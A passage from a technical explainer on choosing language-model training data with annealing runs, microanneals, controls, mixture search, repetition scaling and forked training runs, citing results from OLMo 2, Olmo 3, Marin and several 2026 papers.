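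The peak learning rate of the trunk seems to matter less. The OLMo 2 team trained four versions of the 7B model with peak rates from 3 × 10⁻⁴ to 12 × 10⁻⁴, then annealed each from its 300B-token checkpoint for 50B tokens. Higher peak rates led to a higher loss before the anneal, but the anneal then reduced the loss by more, which roughly cancelled the difference. The finished models scored between 62.5 and 64.1 on a set of nine tasks. A team that starts from someone else's checkpoint can probably accept the peak rate it was trained with.

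### From upsampling to microanneals

Blakeney, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Does your data spark joy?*, used the end of a training run both to improve a model and to find out which data helped. They trained a 7B model on 1 trillion tokens, about 71% of them from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For the last part of the run, they dropped the less filtered half of that web text and upsampled code and small specialised datasets such as Wikipedia, meaning they gave them a larger share of the mixture than usual. Code rose from 22% to 35% and the specialised datasets from 7% to 35%.

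The new mixture replaced the original mixture partway through the trunk's own schedule, so the design is closer to a fork than to an annealing run. The control is the same model finished on the original mixture (the 0% row below). HumanEval tests whether a model can write short programs, and the last column averages a suite of 35 tasks.

| Share of training on the new mixture | MMLU | GSM8K | HumanEval | Suite average |
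|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 35.69 | 14.71 | 17.23 | 35.37 |
| 5% | 40.20 | 16.98 | 18.50 | 37.63 |
| 10% | 43.19 | 20.47 | 20.39 | 38.46 |
| 20% | 42.59 | 22.97 | 23.40 | 39.32 |
| 30% | 41.78 | 24.56 | 24.17 | 38.89 |

MMLU scores were highest with 10% of training on the new mixture, while maths and programming scores were still improving at 30%. Blakeney and colleagues infer that using the new mixture for the whole run would produce a worse general-purpose model. This is plausible, but no run tested it, and the evidence is a fall of 1.4 points on MMLU and less than half a point on the suite average.

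Blakeney and colleagues also reran the 10% version without its maths datasets, which is close to what teams now do with individual sources. The GSM8K score fell from 20.47 to 11.37, below the control, and the MMLU score fell from 43.19 to 29.71. They conclude that these datasets account for most of the model's mathematical ability, with or without upsampling.

This conclusion seems too strong. Reading comprehension also fell, from 43.35 to 26.48, more than ten points below the control, and it is hard to see why a lack of maths in the last 100B tokens would cause that. The maths datasets may have supplied something besides maths, such as practice with question formats, or the single run may have gone wrong. The trunk had also already seen the maths datasets during its first 900B tokens, and branching cannot remove that exposure.

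The Llama 3 developers tested one dataset at a time with a true annealing run. They took an 8B model halfway through training and lowered the learning rate linearly to zero over 40B tokens, with the new dataset making up 30% of the data mix and the default mixture the rest. At that length, screening twenty datasets would take 800B tokens.

The OLMo 2 team ran much shorter anneals, which they called microanneals. They mixed each maths source with roughly the same amount of general web text and lowered the learning rate to zero over one pass through the mix. Nineteen microanneals used about 7B tokens each. Their total of 130B tokens was less than the 150B used for the three anneals whose weights were averaged to make the final 7B-parameter model.

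### What the OLMo 2 microanneals found

*2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports three of these experiments in detail, all starting from a 7B model at the end of pretraining. The maths token counts in this table are calculated from the published totals and web-text shares.

| Microanneal | Maths tokens | All tokens | MMLU | GSM8K sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (checkpoint) | – | – | 59.8 | 28.5 |
| 35% maths, 65% web | 0.20B | 0.58B | 60.1 | 63.5 |
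| 10% maths, 90% web | 0.20B | 1.72B | 60.9 | 61.0 |
| Maths data twice | 0.40B | 0.80B | 60.3 | 66.0 |
| Maths data four times | 0.81B | 1.57B | 60.5 | 65.0 |
| TinyGSM, answers as code | 1.65B | 3.17B | 60.4 | 25.0 |
| TinyGSM, rewritten in prose | 3.07B | 6.40B | 61.4 | 65.5 |
| TinyGSM, rewritten, twice | 6.14B | 12.6B | 62.1 | 70.0 |

The first experiment compared a 35/65 mixture with a nominal 10/90 mixture that actually contained about 88% web text. Both contained the same 200M maths tokens and differed only in the amount of web text, so the experiment shows that diluting a fixed amount of maths data did little harm. The team concluded that maths data need not make up a large share of the anneal, so long as some are present. Testing whether a small amount is enough would require another experiment that keeps the total number of tokens fixed and reduces the maths data.

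The second experiment repeated the maths data. Two copies scored 66.0 and four scored 65.0, against 63.5 for one. (The text of the paper gives 61 for the single copy, which makes the gain from using two copies look twice as large.) With 200 questions, each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so these results can't show whether repetition helps. They do suggest that four copies cause no great harm, which is useful for a team with little data. In pretraining experiments for Olmo 3 with a limited pool of text, Ettinger and colleagues got better results by including several copies of the best documents.

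The third result is the clearest. TinyGSM is a collection of synthetic word problems with answers in Python. The team made one version by annotating each line of code with its numerical result, and another by having a language model rewrite the problems and answers in ordinary language. The model scored 25.0 after training on the code version and 65.5 after training on the rewritten version. The rewritten version had nearly twice as many tokens, but a 40-point difference is far too large for that to explain.

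All of these experiments used the unannealed checkpoint as the baseline. This hardly matters for GSM8K, since the 50B-token control described above moved that score by only 1.5 points. The MMLU scores, however, rise almost in step with the length of the run, whichever maths data was used, and the control reached 61.8 with no new data. The cooldown alone may well explain these scores. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added systematic baselines to the method.

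As another precaution, the OLMo 2 team looked at only 200 of GSM8K's 1,319 test questions while choosing data. The final 7B model scored 67.5 on GSM8K, up from 24.1 before midtraining. However, GSM8K tests only one kind of problem, and the maths data included the benchmark's training questions and versions of them with the numbers changed, so a high score is weak evidence of better mathematics in general.

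### When good data lose to the control

Data sources that developers usually regard as high quality don't always improve benchmark results in annealing tests. Marin, a project that develops language models in public, tested several such sources, including Wikipedia and scientific papers. The retrospective on its 8B model describes short cooldowns on about 70% pretraining data and 30% data from the source under test. These runs consistently lowered the loss on text similar to the new source, but on benchmark tasks none of them beat the control, which used only pretraining data.

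The team's explanation is that the added encyclopedia text displaced ordinary web pages, which include quizzes and lists of questions with answers. A model learns from these how to handle a benchmark's format. Encyclopedia articles contain few of them, so a model that gets 30% more encyclopedia text gets less practice with questions. The team then added FLAN, a large collection of tasks written as instructions and answers. A mixture of 70% pretraining data, 15% FLAN and 15% high-quality text gave the best results. With 30% FLAN and no high-quality text, the model did worse than the control.

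A second set of runs complicates this. In *Different Data Ablations on Cooldown Annealing*, Marin researchers annealed an 8B checkpoint, mostly for 50B tokens, on these mixtures:

- web text only, as the control;
- 85% web text and 15% FLAN;
- 70% web text and 30% science text, which a filter had picked to suit the science questions in MMLU;
- 70% web text, 15% science text and 15% FLAN;
- 70% web text, 15% science text and 15% of the same kind of text rewritten as questions and answers;
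- 70% web text and 30% rewritten science text.

The two mixtures with rewritten text did best on the science questions, scoring about two points above the control. Here the mixtures with FLAN did worse on average than those without it. FLAN seems to help when the other new data lack questions and answers, and otherwise just to take up space in the mixture, though two sets of experiments are weak evidence for a general rule.

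The researchers also ran a 100B-token anneal with 40% original science text. It performed about as well as the 50B-token anneal with rewritten text, so they estimate that rewriting reduces the science data needed by a factor of 2.6. The comparison may understate the value of rewriting, because the longer run had twice as much total training, which should have helped it. However, both the filter and the evaluation used MMLU's science subjects, and a two-point gain there may not carry over to other science questions.

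Every annealing test also switches the model to a different data mixture in the middle of the run, and the switch itself may affect the results. In *#934 Phoenix Cooldown Mix Ablation*, Marin researchers say that their earlier ablations hadn't carefully controlled for this. They designed a comparison with four branches: the original pretraining mixture, a new pool of web text with code, that pool plus the OLMo 2 midtraining data, and all of this plus further sources. Comparing the first two branches measures the effect of changing the base mixture. The last two add sources to the new base, so the second branch is the proper control for them.

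The same precaution applies to anyone who replaces the replay data when adding a candidate. If the original pretraining data have run out, for example, the control has to use the same substitute as the other branches.

Marin's main run shows how much switching datasets can affect the loss. In the first long cooldown, the team moved from one version of a web dataset to a more heavily filtered one, and the loss on a standard set of English web pages rose considerably. In the second, which used different web text, that loss fell a lot. The team attributes both changes to formatting differences but hasn't investigated them. In an earlier phase, it traced a similar rise to a space at the end of each validation text, which the training data never had. Until someone has checked the formatting, a change in loss on one validation set is therefore poor evidence that a dataset taught the model anything.

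The timing also affects the result. After its first cooldown, Marin continued training at the low final learning rate to patch some weaknesses. Adding synthetic maths data raised GSM8K from 50.9% to 61.1%. Adding FLAN, which had helped in the microanneals, left MMLU at about 65%. The starting model, learning rate and rest of the mixture all differed from those in the microanneals, and any of these differences could be the reason.

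Some tests show little or no benefit. Marin's *Selected Experiment Reports* lists three cooldown ablations on Wikipedia, scientific papers and Stack Exchange (a network of question-and-answer sites), each converted to Markdown, a simple text format that preserves headings and tables. The conclusion for all three is "No major improvement compared to control." The team still included such data in its final cooldown, partly for a good reason that a benchmark average wouldn't reveal: many applications now use Markdown, and an earlier checkpoint had handled it worse than Llama 8B.

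Large gains need checking as well. In *Medical Data Anneal*, Marin researchers trained on about 500M tokens of medical questions and answers, repeated four times. The average over six medical and biological subjects in MMLU rose from 59.9% to 72.1%. They suspected that test questions had leaked into the training data and found that one dataset overlapped heavily with MMLU. After decontamination, the average was 60.3%. The 12-point gain was therefore mostly not real, but biology scores fell sharply for an unknown reason while the other subjects did well, so the gain for medicine alone could be well above zero.

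### Searching for proportions with adapters

An annealing run tests one mixture, but a team with several promising sources also has to decide how much of each to use, and the number of possible mixtures grows quickly with the number of sources. *Always Learning, Always Mixing* (Hu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) proposes OP-MIX, a way to search these mixtures with less compute. It uses low-rank adapters (LoRA), which are small sets of extra weights that a researcher trains while leaving the model's own weights unchanged.

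The method has four steps. Starting from the current checkpoint, the researcher trains one adapter on the old mixture and one on each new dataset. Next comes a weighted average of the adapters,

$$\theta(\alpha)=\alpha_{\text{old}}\,\theta_{\text{old}}+\sum_{k}\alpha_k\,\theta_k,$$

in which the shares $\alpha$ add up to one. The averaged adapter stands in for a model trained on the datasets in those proportions. The researcher tries many values of $\alpha$, which requires only evaluation and no further training, and fits a smooth curve to the loss on each type of text:

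$$\hat g_j(\alpha)=c_j+\exp(A_j^{\top}\alpha).$$

Finally, they find the shares with the lowest average predicted loss, with a penalty for straying too far from a mixture chosen in advance, and train the full model on those shares. With five new datasets, they need six adapters, however many mixtures they consider.

It works to the extent that two approximations hold: that averaging separately trained models resembles training on mixed data, and that adapters resemble full training. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{merge}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{LoRA}}$ be the largest errors these cause in the predicted loss at any share. With one new dataset, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues show that

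$$J(\hat\alpha)-J(\alpha^*)\le 2\,(\varepsilon_{\text{merge}}+\varepsilon_{\text{LoRA}}),$$

where $J$ is the true loss plus the penalty, $\hat\alpha$ the share the method picks and $\alpha^*$ the best one. The factor of two is there because the prediction can be too optimistic about the share it picks and too pessimistic about the one it should have picked. The bound is only useful if both errors are small, and that is a matter for experiment.

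To check the predictions, Hu, Gandhi and colleagues trained models fully at a range of mixtures. The measured and predicted curves were close. They used pretrained models of 150M to 530M parameters and trained them on five new datasets in sequence, in five different orders. The mixtures chosen by OP-MIX led to an average loss 0.9% above that of the best mixture in the sweep, compared with 2.9% for a fixed 10% share of replay data. OP-MIX also nearly matched full retraining on all the data, with up to 66% less compute.

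The adapters worked well for choosing a mixture, but merging them into the model instead of running the final training gave significantly worse results. A team could therefore use adapters to narrow down the options, then run ordinary anneals on the few that remain. But the agreement has so far been shown only for models up to 530M parameters in this kind of training, with a handful of datasets and with loss as the main measure. Marin's experience suggests that the mixture with the lowest loss won't always do best on benchmarks.

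### From raw scores to a decision

Suppose a team has a 7B checkpoint and two candidate data sources for its final cooldown, biology textbooks and answers from a biology forum, with 3B tokens of each. It runs three anneals of 10B tokens: a control on replay data, and one for each candidate, in which that candidate makes up 30% of the tokens. Before looking at the scores, the team decides to accept a source if the gain on 2,000 unused science questions is more than twice the standard error and neither of two other benchmarks drops by more than a point. These figures are invented.

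| Branch | Science | General knowledge | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint, no anneal | 52.0 | 60.1 | 18.3 |
| Control | 55.5 | 62.4 | 20.1 |
| Textbooks | 58.4 | 62.2 | 19.5 |
| Forum answers | 55.9 | 62.6 | 20.7 |

Both sources appear to help when compared with the checkpoint, as science scores rise by 6.4 points with the textbooks and 3.9 with the forum. Subtracting the control's gain of 3.5 points leaves branch effects of 2.9 points for the textbooks and 0.4 for the forum.

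All branches answer the same questions, so the team only needs to look at those on which two models differ. Say the textbook model is right and the control wrong on 248 questions, and the reverse is true of 190. The difference is 58 questions, or 2.9 points, and its standard error is approximately

$$\frac{\sqrt{248+190}}{2000}\approx 1.0\text{ point}.$$

The textbooks pass, with a gain of almost three standard errors. The forum model beats the control on 215 questions and loses on 207, a gain of 0.4 points with the same standard error, so it fails. The textbooks lower the score by 0.2 points in general knowledge and 0.6 in programming, both within the limit. This standard error reflects only the choice of questions. Scores will also vary between runs that differ only in their random seed, and the team needs at least a second control to see by how much.

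The team accepts the textbooks but still has to choose their share of the cooldown data. In the test, textbooks made up 30% of 10B tokens, which was exactly one pass through them. In a real cooldown of 100B tokens, a 30% share would mean ten passes, which nobody has tested, while a single pass would make up only 3%. The sensible choice is to start near 3% and run another anneal with repeated textbook data before raising the share much further. A longer anneal would be worthwhile when two good sources score closely, because their ranking can change with the length of the anneal.

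At the rates used earlier for a model of about this size, the three anneals take roughly 1,100 H100 hours and cost about $2,200. If the team had skipped the control, it would have saved about $700 but put the forum answers into its final mixture.

### Why teams prefer this to small models trained from scratch

The main reason is that small models score near chance on hard benchmarks, as *Zyda-2* describes. Even Blakeney and colleagues' 7B model scored only 24.70% on MMLU after 500B tokens, about the same as guessing among four answers, and 35.69% after a trillion. On HumanEval, though, the same model scored about as well at 500B tokens as at a trillion, so the problem with small runs is less severe for programming.

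Dataset size is another reason. The maths data in the first OLMo 2 microanneals came to about 200M tokens, far too few to train a useful model from scratch. But a model that could already read and do some arithmetic gained over 30 points on GSM8K from this data. The Llama 3 developers also consider annealing more efficient than training a full series of small models at increasing sizes for every small dataset.

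The data that works best for a small model may not work best for a large one. Hu, Gandhi and colleagues compared OP-MIX with OLMix, which trains separate small models on randomly chosen mixtures and extrapolates from them. At each of three model sizes, the mixtures from OP-MIX gave 5 to 6% lower perplexity (a measure of prediction error derived from the loss). They suggest that a small separate model learns differently from the one it stands in for. They add that published models seldom come with a small counterpart, so a team that starts from someone else's model may have no suitable small model to test on.

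Small from-scratch runs have one advantage over anneals, in that they include the new data from the first step. A team choosing most of its pretraining text, rather than a source for the last few per cent, therefore has good reason to run some alongside its anneals.

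## Checking that a data ranking survives a longer run

A microanneal scores each dataset at only one training length. Choosing data by that score assumes that the best dataset at 5B tokens would also be the best at 50B or 100B. Most of the tests described so far rest on this assumption, as does *KletterMix* (2026), a report on German training data that compares five mixtures using one 12B-token anneal each. Ostapenko and colleagues ran their comparisons at up to six lengths, and in one comparison the best dataset changed with length.

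### One comparison at six lengths

Their starting point is a decision that a team has to make before any data exist. A company wants billions of tokens of medical text and can either filter them out of the web or pay for a language model to write them. If source $i$ costs $c_i$ per token, a budget $C$ buys $C/c_i$ tokens, and the company wants

$$\arg\max_i\; U\big(D_i(C/c_i)\big),$$

where $D_i(n)$ is a dataset of $n$ tokens from source $i$ and $U$ is its utility.

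To measure utility, Ostapenko and colleagues trained a 7B model on 1T tokens at a constant learning rate and began a linear cooldown planned to last another 336B. All their branches start halfway through this cooldown. They ran anneals of 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 9,000, 18,000 and 36,000 steps, or 2.1B to 75B tokens, each lowering the rate to zero over its own length. One token in ten came from the source under test, so the runs used between 210M and 7.5B new tokens, and they aimed to show each token once. A control on replay data alone went through every length. Then

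$$U(D)=S_{\text{base}}-S_D,$$

where $S_{\text{base}}$ is the control's score and $S_D$ the branch's. The main score is the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between the model's probabilities for the answer options and the truth (1 for the right option, 0 for the others). A positive utility means that the data helped. (One passage in the paper gives the opposite sign for its plots.) Accuracy changes only when the model's favourite option changes, whereas the Brier score also improves as the model grows more confident in the right one. This makes it smoother and easier to fit a curve to.

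The paper is inconsistent about the learning rate at the branch point. Its main text gives 1.515 × 10⁻⁴ as the rate of the first training stage, but the appendix gives 3 × 10⁻⁴ for that stage. The rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ halfway through a linear cooldown from 3 × 10⁻⁴, so the number fits the checkpoint and the description is probably a mistake. If so, the branches have the advantage of continuing at the trunk's own rate, without re-warming. But the trunk was already half cooled, and a team that branches from the constant phase would start at a rate twice as high relative to the peak. Ostapenko and colleagues didn't test whether the starting rate affects their results.

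The medical comparison covered two main sources. One was web text that a small classifier had rated at least 2.5 out of 5 for medical value. The other was text rephrased with a method called WRAP. A 3B model rewrote a million documents with the top rating as scholarly prose, encyclopedia text, and questions and answers.

The rephrased text did better in short runs, but its benefit levelled off while that of the filtered text kept growing, so the filtered text did better in longer runs. The pattern in maths was similar but weaker. TinyGSM, a set of word problems with answers in code, tended to lead at small budgets, while its rewrite in ordinary language gained more from scale. These maths curves plot utility against compute, and the paper estimates that producing a token of the rewrite takes less than a third as much compute as producing a token of the original, which accounts for part of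 the rewrite's advantage. The choice of benchmark also matters. In *2 OLMo 2 Furious* the rewrite beat the code version by 40 points on GSM8K in a short run, while the comparison here uses the maths subjects of MMLU.

### Why the rephrased text fell behind

Ostapenko and colleagues suspect that rewritten text is less useful in long runs because it lacks diversity. They measured the share of short word sequences in each dataset that were distinct, and it was higher in the filtered text at every sequence length. Rewriting a million documents in several styles produces more tokens but few new facts. A short run may end before the model has learned everything in those documents, while a long run repeats the same content in different words.

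This is plausible, but the comparison changes both which documents were selected and whether they were rewritten. The rephrased documents all had the top rating, while the filtered ones needed only half that rating. When the team annealed on unrewritten top-rated documents alone, the model did worse than the control. The rephrased dataset also contains its own source documents, which make up 2.25B of its roughly 5B tokens. The narrow selection, rather than the rewriting, may therefore explain the result. A run on rewrites of the broader selection would have separated the two effects. The maths results do show that synthetic data don't have to level off this early.

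The evidence for the reversal has several weaknesses. Every condition except the control has a single seed, and Ostapenko and colleagues say that the rephrased text gave especially erratic results in short runs, where its lead appears. That text was expensive to make, so its runs stop at 18,000 steps, and the comparison at 36,000 steps is between a completed run on filtered text and an extrapolated curve for the rephrased text. TinyGSM has only 1.8B tokens, enough for about 9,000 steps without repetition. The team also tuned the 10% share and the rating threshold on the filtered medical text, which gives that source a small advantage. Still, the reversal appears in their plot of completed runs, so it doesn't depend on the extrapolation, and they cite an earlier study in which Chang and colleagues saw something similar in much smaller models.

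The study also compares short anneals only with longer anneals, and even the longest is shorter than Olmo 3's 100B-token midtraining. The ranking at 75B tokens may not match the ranking from two from-scratch runs, which the study didn't include.

### Fitting a curve instead of trusting one score

With results at several lengths, a team can fit a curve to each source. The form that Ostapenko and colleagues give is

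$$\Delta_i(c)=a_i+b_i\log c,$$

where $\Delta_i$ is the gain over the control and $c$ the compute spent on source $i$. This may include only the cost of producing the data, which suits a dataset that will serve several models, or also the cost of the anneal. The intercept $a_i$ reflects how the source does in a short run and the slope $b_i$ how much it gains from more. Two sources with different slopes change places where

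$$\log c^{*}=\frac{a_1-a_2}{b_2-b_1}.$$

Here is an invented example, with gains in thousandths of a Brier point and the number of new tokens in place of compute:

| New tokens | Source A | Source B | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21B | 6.0 | 3.0 | measured |
| 0.42B | 6.6 | 4.6 | measured |
| 0.84B | 7.2 | 6.2 | measured |
| 1.68B | 7.8 | 7.8 | predicted |
| 7.5B | 9.1 | 11.3 | predicted |

Source A wins all three measured comparisons, but its lead shrinks by one point with each doubling, so the curves cross at three doublings. A team that looked only at the winners would miss this. The crossing point is sensitive to error. If source B gains 1.3 points per doubling instead of 1.6, source A's lead lasts until about 4.1B tokens.

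Extrapolation also depends on the shape of the curve. The paper's formula is logarithmic, but its plots use scales on which a power law is a straight line. The two curves can agree over the measured lengths and diverge at longer ones. Neither curve can turn downwards if its slope is positive, although Ostapenko and colleagues think the rephrased text eventually becomes harmful.

In practice, results do change with the length of the run. *PRISM* (2026), a study of midtraining, trained a 3B model on the same mixture of maths and code for four different lengths. Between 10.5B and 31.5B tokens, the maths average rose from 40.21 to 42.42, while the code average fell with each increase in length, from 9.59 to 7.62. A longer run can also show a much larger benefit than a short one. Ettinger and colleagues tested CraneCode, a dataset of rewritten Python that imitates an existing one called SwallowCode.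 With 5B tokens, CraneCode raised the HumanEval score by 5.0 points, compared with 10.3 for SwallowCode. With 12.5B tokens, CraneCode raised it by 13.5.

A curve is most useful for deciding which longer run to do next. If the curves for two data sources stay far apart up to the planned length, the team can probably stop. If the curves approach each other, the team should train on both sources at the longest length its compute budget allows. It should also repeat the shortest runs with new seeds, because an outlier among them changes the slope of the fitted line.

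All six lengths together take 147B tokens. At the speed Ostapenko and colleagues report, this requires about 4,000 H100 hours per source, or $8,000 at the price used earlier. Leaving out the longest run roughly halves the cost. They justify such spending by the cost of a wrong choice, estimating that generating 100B tokens with a 70B model costs $500,000 to $1 million. But their own inputs (1.4 × 10²² operations at 300 trillion a second, on GPUs that cost $2 an hour) give about $26,000. Real generation runs well below that speed and so costs more, but when data are cheap to make, the case for fitting full curves is weaker than they suggest.

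They also sketch a rule for dividing a budget among several sources. If the gains simply add up, the total is highest when each source gets compute in proportion to its slope:

$$c_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,c_{\max}.$$

They haven't tested this rule, and the assumption behind it is doubtful. In *Domain-Aware Scaling Laws Uncover Data Synergy*, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) estimated how sources affect one another's value, then trained models on the mixtures their estimates rated best and worst. The models ranked as predicted, which suggests that single-source curves aren't enough to choose a mixture.

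### Gains that come from the question format

A ranking can also fail because the test didn't measure what the team cared about. Researchers can put the same multiple-choice question to a model in several formats. In the usual multiple-choice format, the model sees the question with lettered options and picks a letter. In the continuation format, it sees only the question, and researchers compare the probabilities it assigns to the text of each answer. In a generative format, it writes an answer.

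Ostapenko and colleagues found that the format can decide whether a dataset seems to help at all. One of their rewriting styles produced questions and answers modelled on MMLU, with examples from MMLU's validation set in the prompt. They compared three datasets in anneals of 1,000 to 4,000 steps, looking at the medical subjects of MMLU:

- With the full rephrased dataset, the model beat the control in all three formats.
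- Without the MMLU-style questions, it fell below the control in the multiple-choice and generative formats, but its continuation scores held up.
- With Wikipedia articles that had nothing to do with medicine, plus MMLU-style questions about them, its multiple-choice and generative scores rose a great deal, and its continuation scores showed no visible effect.

The Wikipedia branch is the most informative because its data could hardly have taught the model any medicine. The model learned what multiple-choice questions look like and how to answer them. The same seems to have happened with another source, filtered documents to which a model had added instruction-style tasks. That source matched the rephrased text in the multiple-choice format but did no better than the control in the continuation format.

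Their remedy is to use the continuation format as the main measure when testing what a model learns from a dataset. A team that also needs good multiple-choice scores can use the Wikipedia branch as a second control. In this branch, unrelated text with the same style of questions at the same share replaces the candidate dataset, and the team counts only the candidate's gain over the branch. This also guards against the opposite error, which Marin ran into with encyclopedia text.

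The format of the training data can hide a real gain as well as create a false one. Ettinger and colleagues ran microanneals on the same instruction data with and without the special markers that separate turns in a chat. With the markers, the GSM8K score fell from 49.43 to 0 because the model had learned to output them, which disrupted the scoring program's reading of its answers. A version with ordinary words in place of the markers scored 46.02, so the chat layout itself did little harm. They removed both the markers and the layout from the final data. They also found that all of GSM8K had leaked into their midtraining sources, yet the model scored higher after they removed the leaked questions. This is probably because the leaked copies had a different format from the test, an explanation they credit to the Marin team.

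### Repetition

The anneals of Ostapenko and colleagues were meant to show each new token once. In a longer run at the same share, a small dataset can come round many times, as the textbooks would have in the earlier example. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, write the number of passes as

$$r=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}},$$

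where $h$ is the dataset's share of the mixture, $D_{\text{total}}$ the length of the run and $D_{\text{target}}$ the size of the dataset.

Some repetition is harmless. An often-cited result by Muennighoff and colleagues is that about four passes over a single dataset are nearly as good as fresh text. Sedova and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models from scratch, of 101M to 805M parameters, and found that a scarce dataset tolerates more when it is mixed with plenty of other text, with the best results at up to 15 to 20 passes. They model its effective size as

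$$D_T=D_{\text{target}}\left[1+r_1\left(1-e^{-(r-1)/r_1}\right)\right],$$

where $r_1$ is a constant fitted to the results. The first few repeats count almost in full, and however long training goes on, the dataset is never worth more than $1+r_1$ times its size. A short test falls on the early, steep part of this curve and a long run on the flat part.

A longer run can reverse a ranking even when the datasets don't differ in format or style. Sedova and colleagues compared stricter and looser versions of one quality filter. The top 5% of documents gave the lowest loss until about 5B tokens of training, when the top 10% overtook them because the model had less left to learn from the smaller set. By 30B tokens, the top 10% had reached a loss of 2.33, against 2.80 for the top 1%. A team that chose its filter from a 3B-token test would have picked one that was too strict for the longer run.

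Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, measured how much the best data mixture in a short run can differ from the best one in a longer run. They mixed WikiText, about 117M tokens of good Wikipedia articles, with web text and looked for the mixture that gave a 1.17B model the lowest loss on unseen WikiText. In a run of 3.74B tokens, the best mixture was 85% web text, which meant about five passes over WikiText. In a run one-sixteenth as long, the best mixture had no web text. Training only on WikiText meant two passes over it in the short run, but would have meant 32 in the long one.

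Their remedy is to shrink the dataset along with the run. If a test is $1/S$ as long as the full run, it uses $1/S$ of the documents:

$$\frac{h\,(D_{\text{total}}/S)}{D_{\text{target}}/S}=\frac{h\,D_{\text{total}}}{D_{\text{target}}}.$$

With this correction, a test at one-sixteenth of the length came within 0.10 of the best share. It worked at 124M parameters and above but not at 30M, where the reduced dataset had too few distinct tokens to learn from. With a third source, tests at a single length were no longer enough. The experiments were mostly single runs, all trained from scratch rather than annealed, and scored by loss on the scarce data.

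The idea should carry over to annealing, though it conflicts with the habit of giving the new data a large share. Suppose a team plans to use a 500M-token dataset as 5% of a 100B-token midtraining stage and has 10B tokens for a test:

| Run | Share | Distinct tokens | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planned stage, 100B | 5% | 500M | 10 |
| Test with the same share | 5% | 500M | 1 |
| Test with a tenth of the dataset | 5% | 50M | 10 |
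| Test with a larger share | 50% | 500M | 10 |

The test with the same share does not reproduce the repetition. Using a tenth of the dataset does, but 50M distinct tokens may be too few to have a detectable effect. The 50% test repeats the whole dataset the right number of times, but it halves the amount of other text. Sedova and colleagues argue that this other text makes repetition tolerable, so the test probably exaggerates the harm, and a good result would be reassuring.

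The best data choice can also change with model size. *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (Wang and Kanamori, 2026) tested repeated passes over Proof-Pile-2, a collection of mathematical text, in from-scratch runs that each completed their own schedule. Sixteen passes beat eight in a 50M model, but eight beat sixteen in models of 80M and 520M. At 520M, eight passes gave the lower loss in all twelve pairs of seeds, by about half a nat (the usual unit of loss), even though the eight-pass runs used half as many training tokens. A small model is therefore a poor guide to how often a larger one should see the same data, which is a good reason to run the test on a branch of the real model.

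### Testing the sources together

For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues added a second kind of test to address several of these problems at once. They began with microanneals on single sources, usually training on 5B tokens of the source mixed with 5B of web text and comparing the result with a control trained on 10B tokens of web text. For maths alone they tried 25 sources in 80 microanneals and kept five. Most sources supplied between 1B and 10B tokens of the final 100B mixture, so a microanneal uses about as much of each source as the final mixture does, but in a much higher concentration and without the other sources.

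The second test, which they call an integration test, was the 100B-token anneal on a whole candidate mixture mentioned earlier. It had the real length, shares and number of repeats. Afterwards they fine-tuned the resulting model on example conversations and evaluated it again, to check that the gains weren't confined to the base model. They went through five rounds and report three:

| Mixture | Base model, average | Maths | Code | After fine-tuning, average |
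|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 49.7 | 47.4 | 23.4 | 35.2 |
| Round 3 | 50.7 | 48.7 | 24.4 | 35.3 |
| Round 5 | 53.1 | 57.1 | 27.7 | 37.3 |

From Round 1 to Round 3, the base model gained a full point, but the fine-tuned model gained almost nothing. From Round 3 to Round 5, both gained about two points. Without the check on the fine-tuned model, the gain from Round 1 to Round 3 would have looked like progress that users might notice. The gains in Round 5 may be larger than they seem, because the team removed benchmark questions from the data only in that round.

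Testing at full scale made the clearest difference for data written for post-training, meaning instructions and worked-out reasoning. In a 5B-token microanneal, two synthetic reasoning datasets raised GSM8K from 18.4 to 26.8 and HumanEval from 7.9 to 19.5, but MMLU dropped from 55.2 to 53.7 and a group of question-answering tasks also lost a little. A team that cared mainly about general knowledge might have left these datasets out. Ettinger and colleagues then ran the Round 3 mixture with and without all its instruction and reasoning data, keeping the total at 100B tokens. The version with these data scored higher in every group of tasks, including the multiple-choice and question-answering groups, and averaged 50.7 overall against 48.8. The two tests didn't add exactly the same data, so the second result doesn't strictly reverse the first, but it is why the final mixture includes both instruction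 and reasoning data.

Other trade-offs persisted at full length. A mixture weighted towards maths, code and reasoning scored 60.8 in maths, against 57.3 for the final mixture, but only 69.6 against 77.4 on multiple-choice questions outside science and technology. A mixture weighted towards web text and questions scored only 27.5 in maths, with almost no gain elsewhere. The final mixture is a compromise between the two. The integration tests also confirmed that cleaning the data had lowered some scores. A matched 100B anneal on the uncleaned data scored substantially higher on some benchmarks, including the reading tests DROP and SQuAD, though memorised answers presumably account for part of the difference.

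The team apparently ran only one integration test per mixture, so small differences between rounds may be noise. When the team later midtrained the 32B model twice with different seeds, the two models differed by 1.3 points in maths, the same as the improvement from Round 1 to Round 3 in the table. Several sources also changed between rounds, so we can't tell which of them improved a score. Finding out requires another run of the same length with one source or group removed, as with the instruction and reasoning data, and each run takes as much training as ten standard microanneals.

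## Forking a run to test a change in data or objective

A fork replays a stretch of the original run with a single edit, so it can show how a particular set of documents affects a particular behaviour. Integration tests can't show this because they compare whole data mixtures.

In 2023, Biderman and colleagues ran well-known early forks of this kind on Pythia, a family of language models with public checkpoints and training data. They swapped the gender of pronouns in the text for the last part of pretraining and found that the models became less biased. Nadkarni and colleagues have since turned the idea into a general procedure and tried it on factual knowledge as well as gender.

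### The procedure step by step

Let $M_{t-1}$ and $M_t$ be two successive checkpoints of the trunk, and $D_t$ the data used to train the model between them. The fork starts at $M_{t-1}$, trains on $D_t'$, an edited version of $D_t$, and ends at a new checkpoint $M_t'$.

1. Select the test questions. They should be ones on which the model shows the behaviour of interest at $M_t$. Nadkarni and colleagues counted a fact as learned at $M_t$ if the model got it wrong at every earlier checkpoint, right at $M_t$, and right from then on until a fixed later step (10,000 for the 1B model and 30,000 for the 7B model). The last condition weeds out some lucky guesses.
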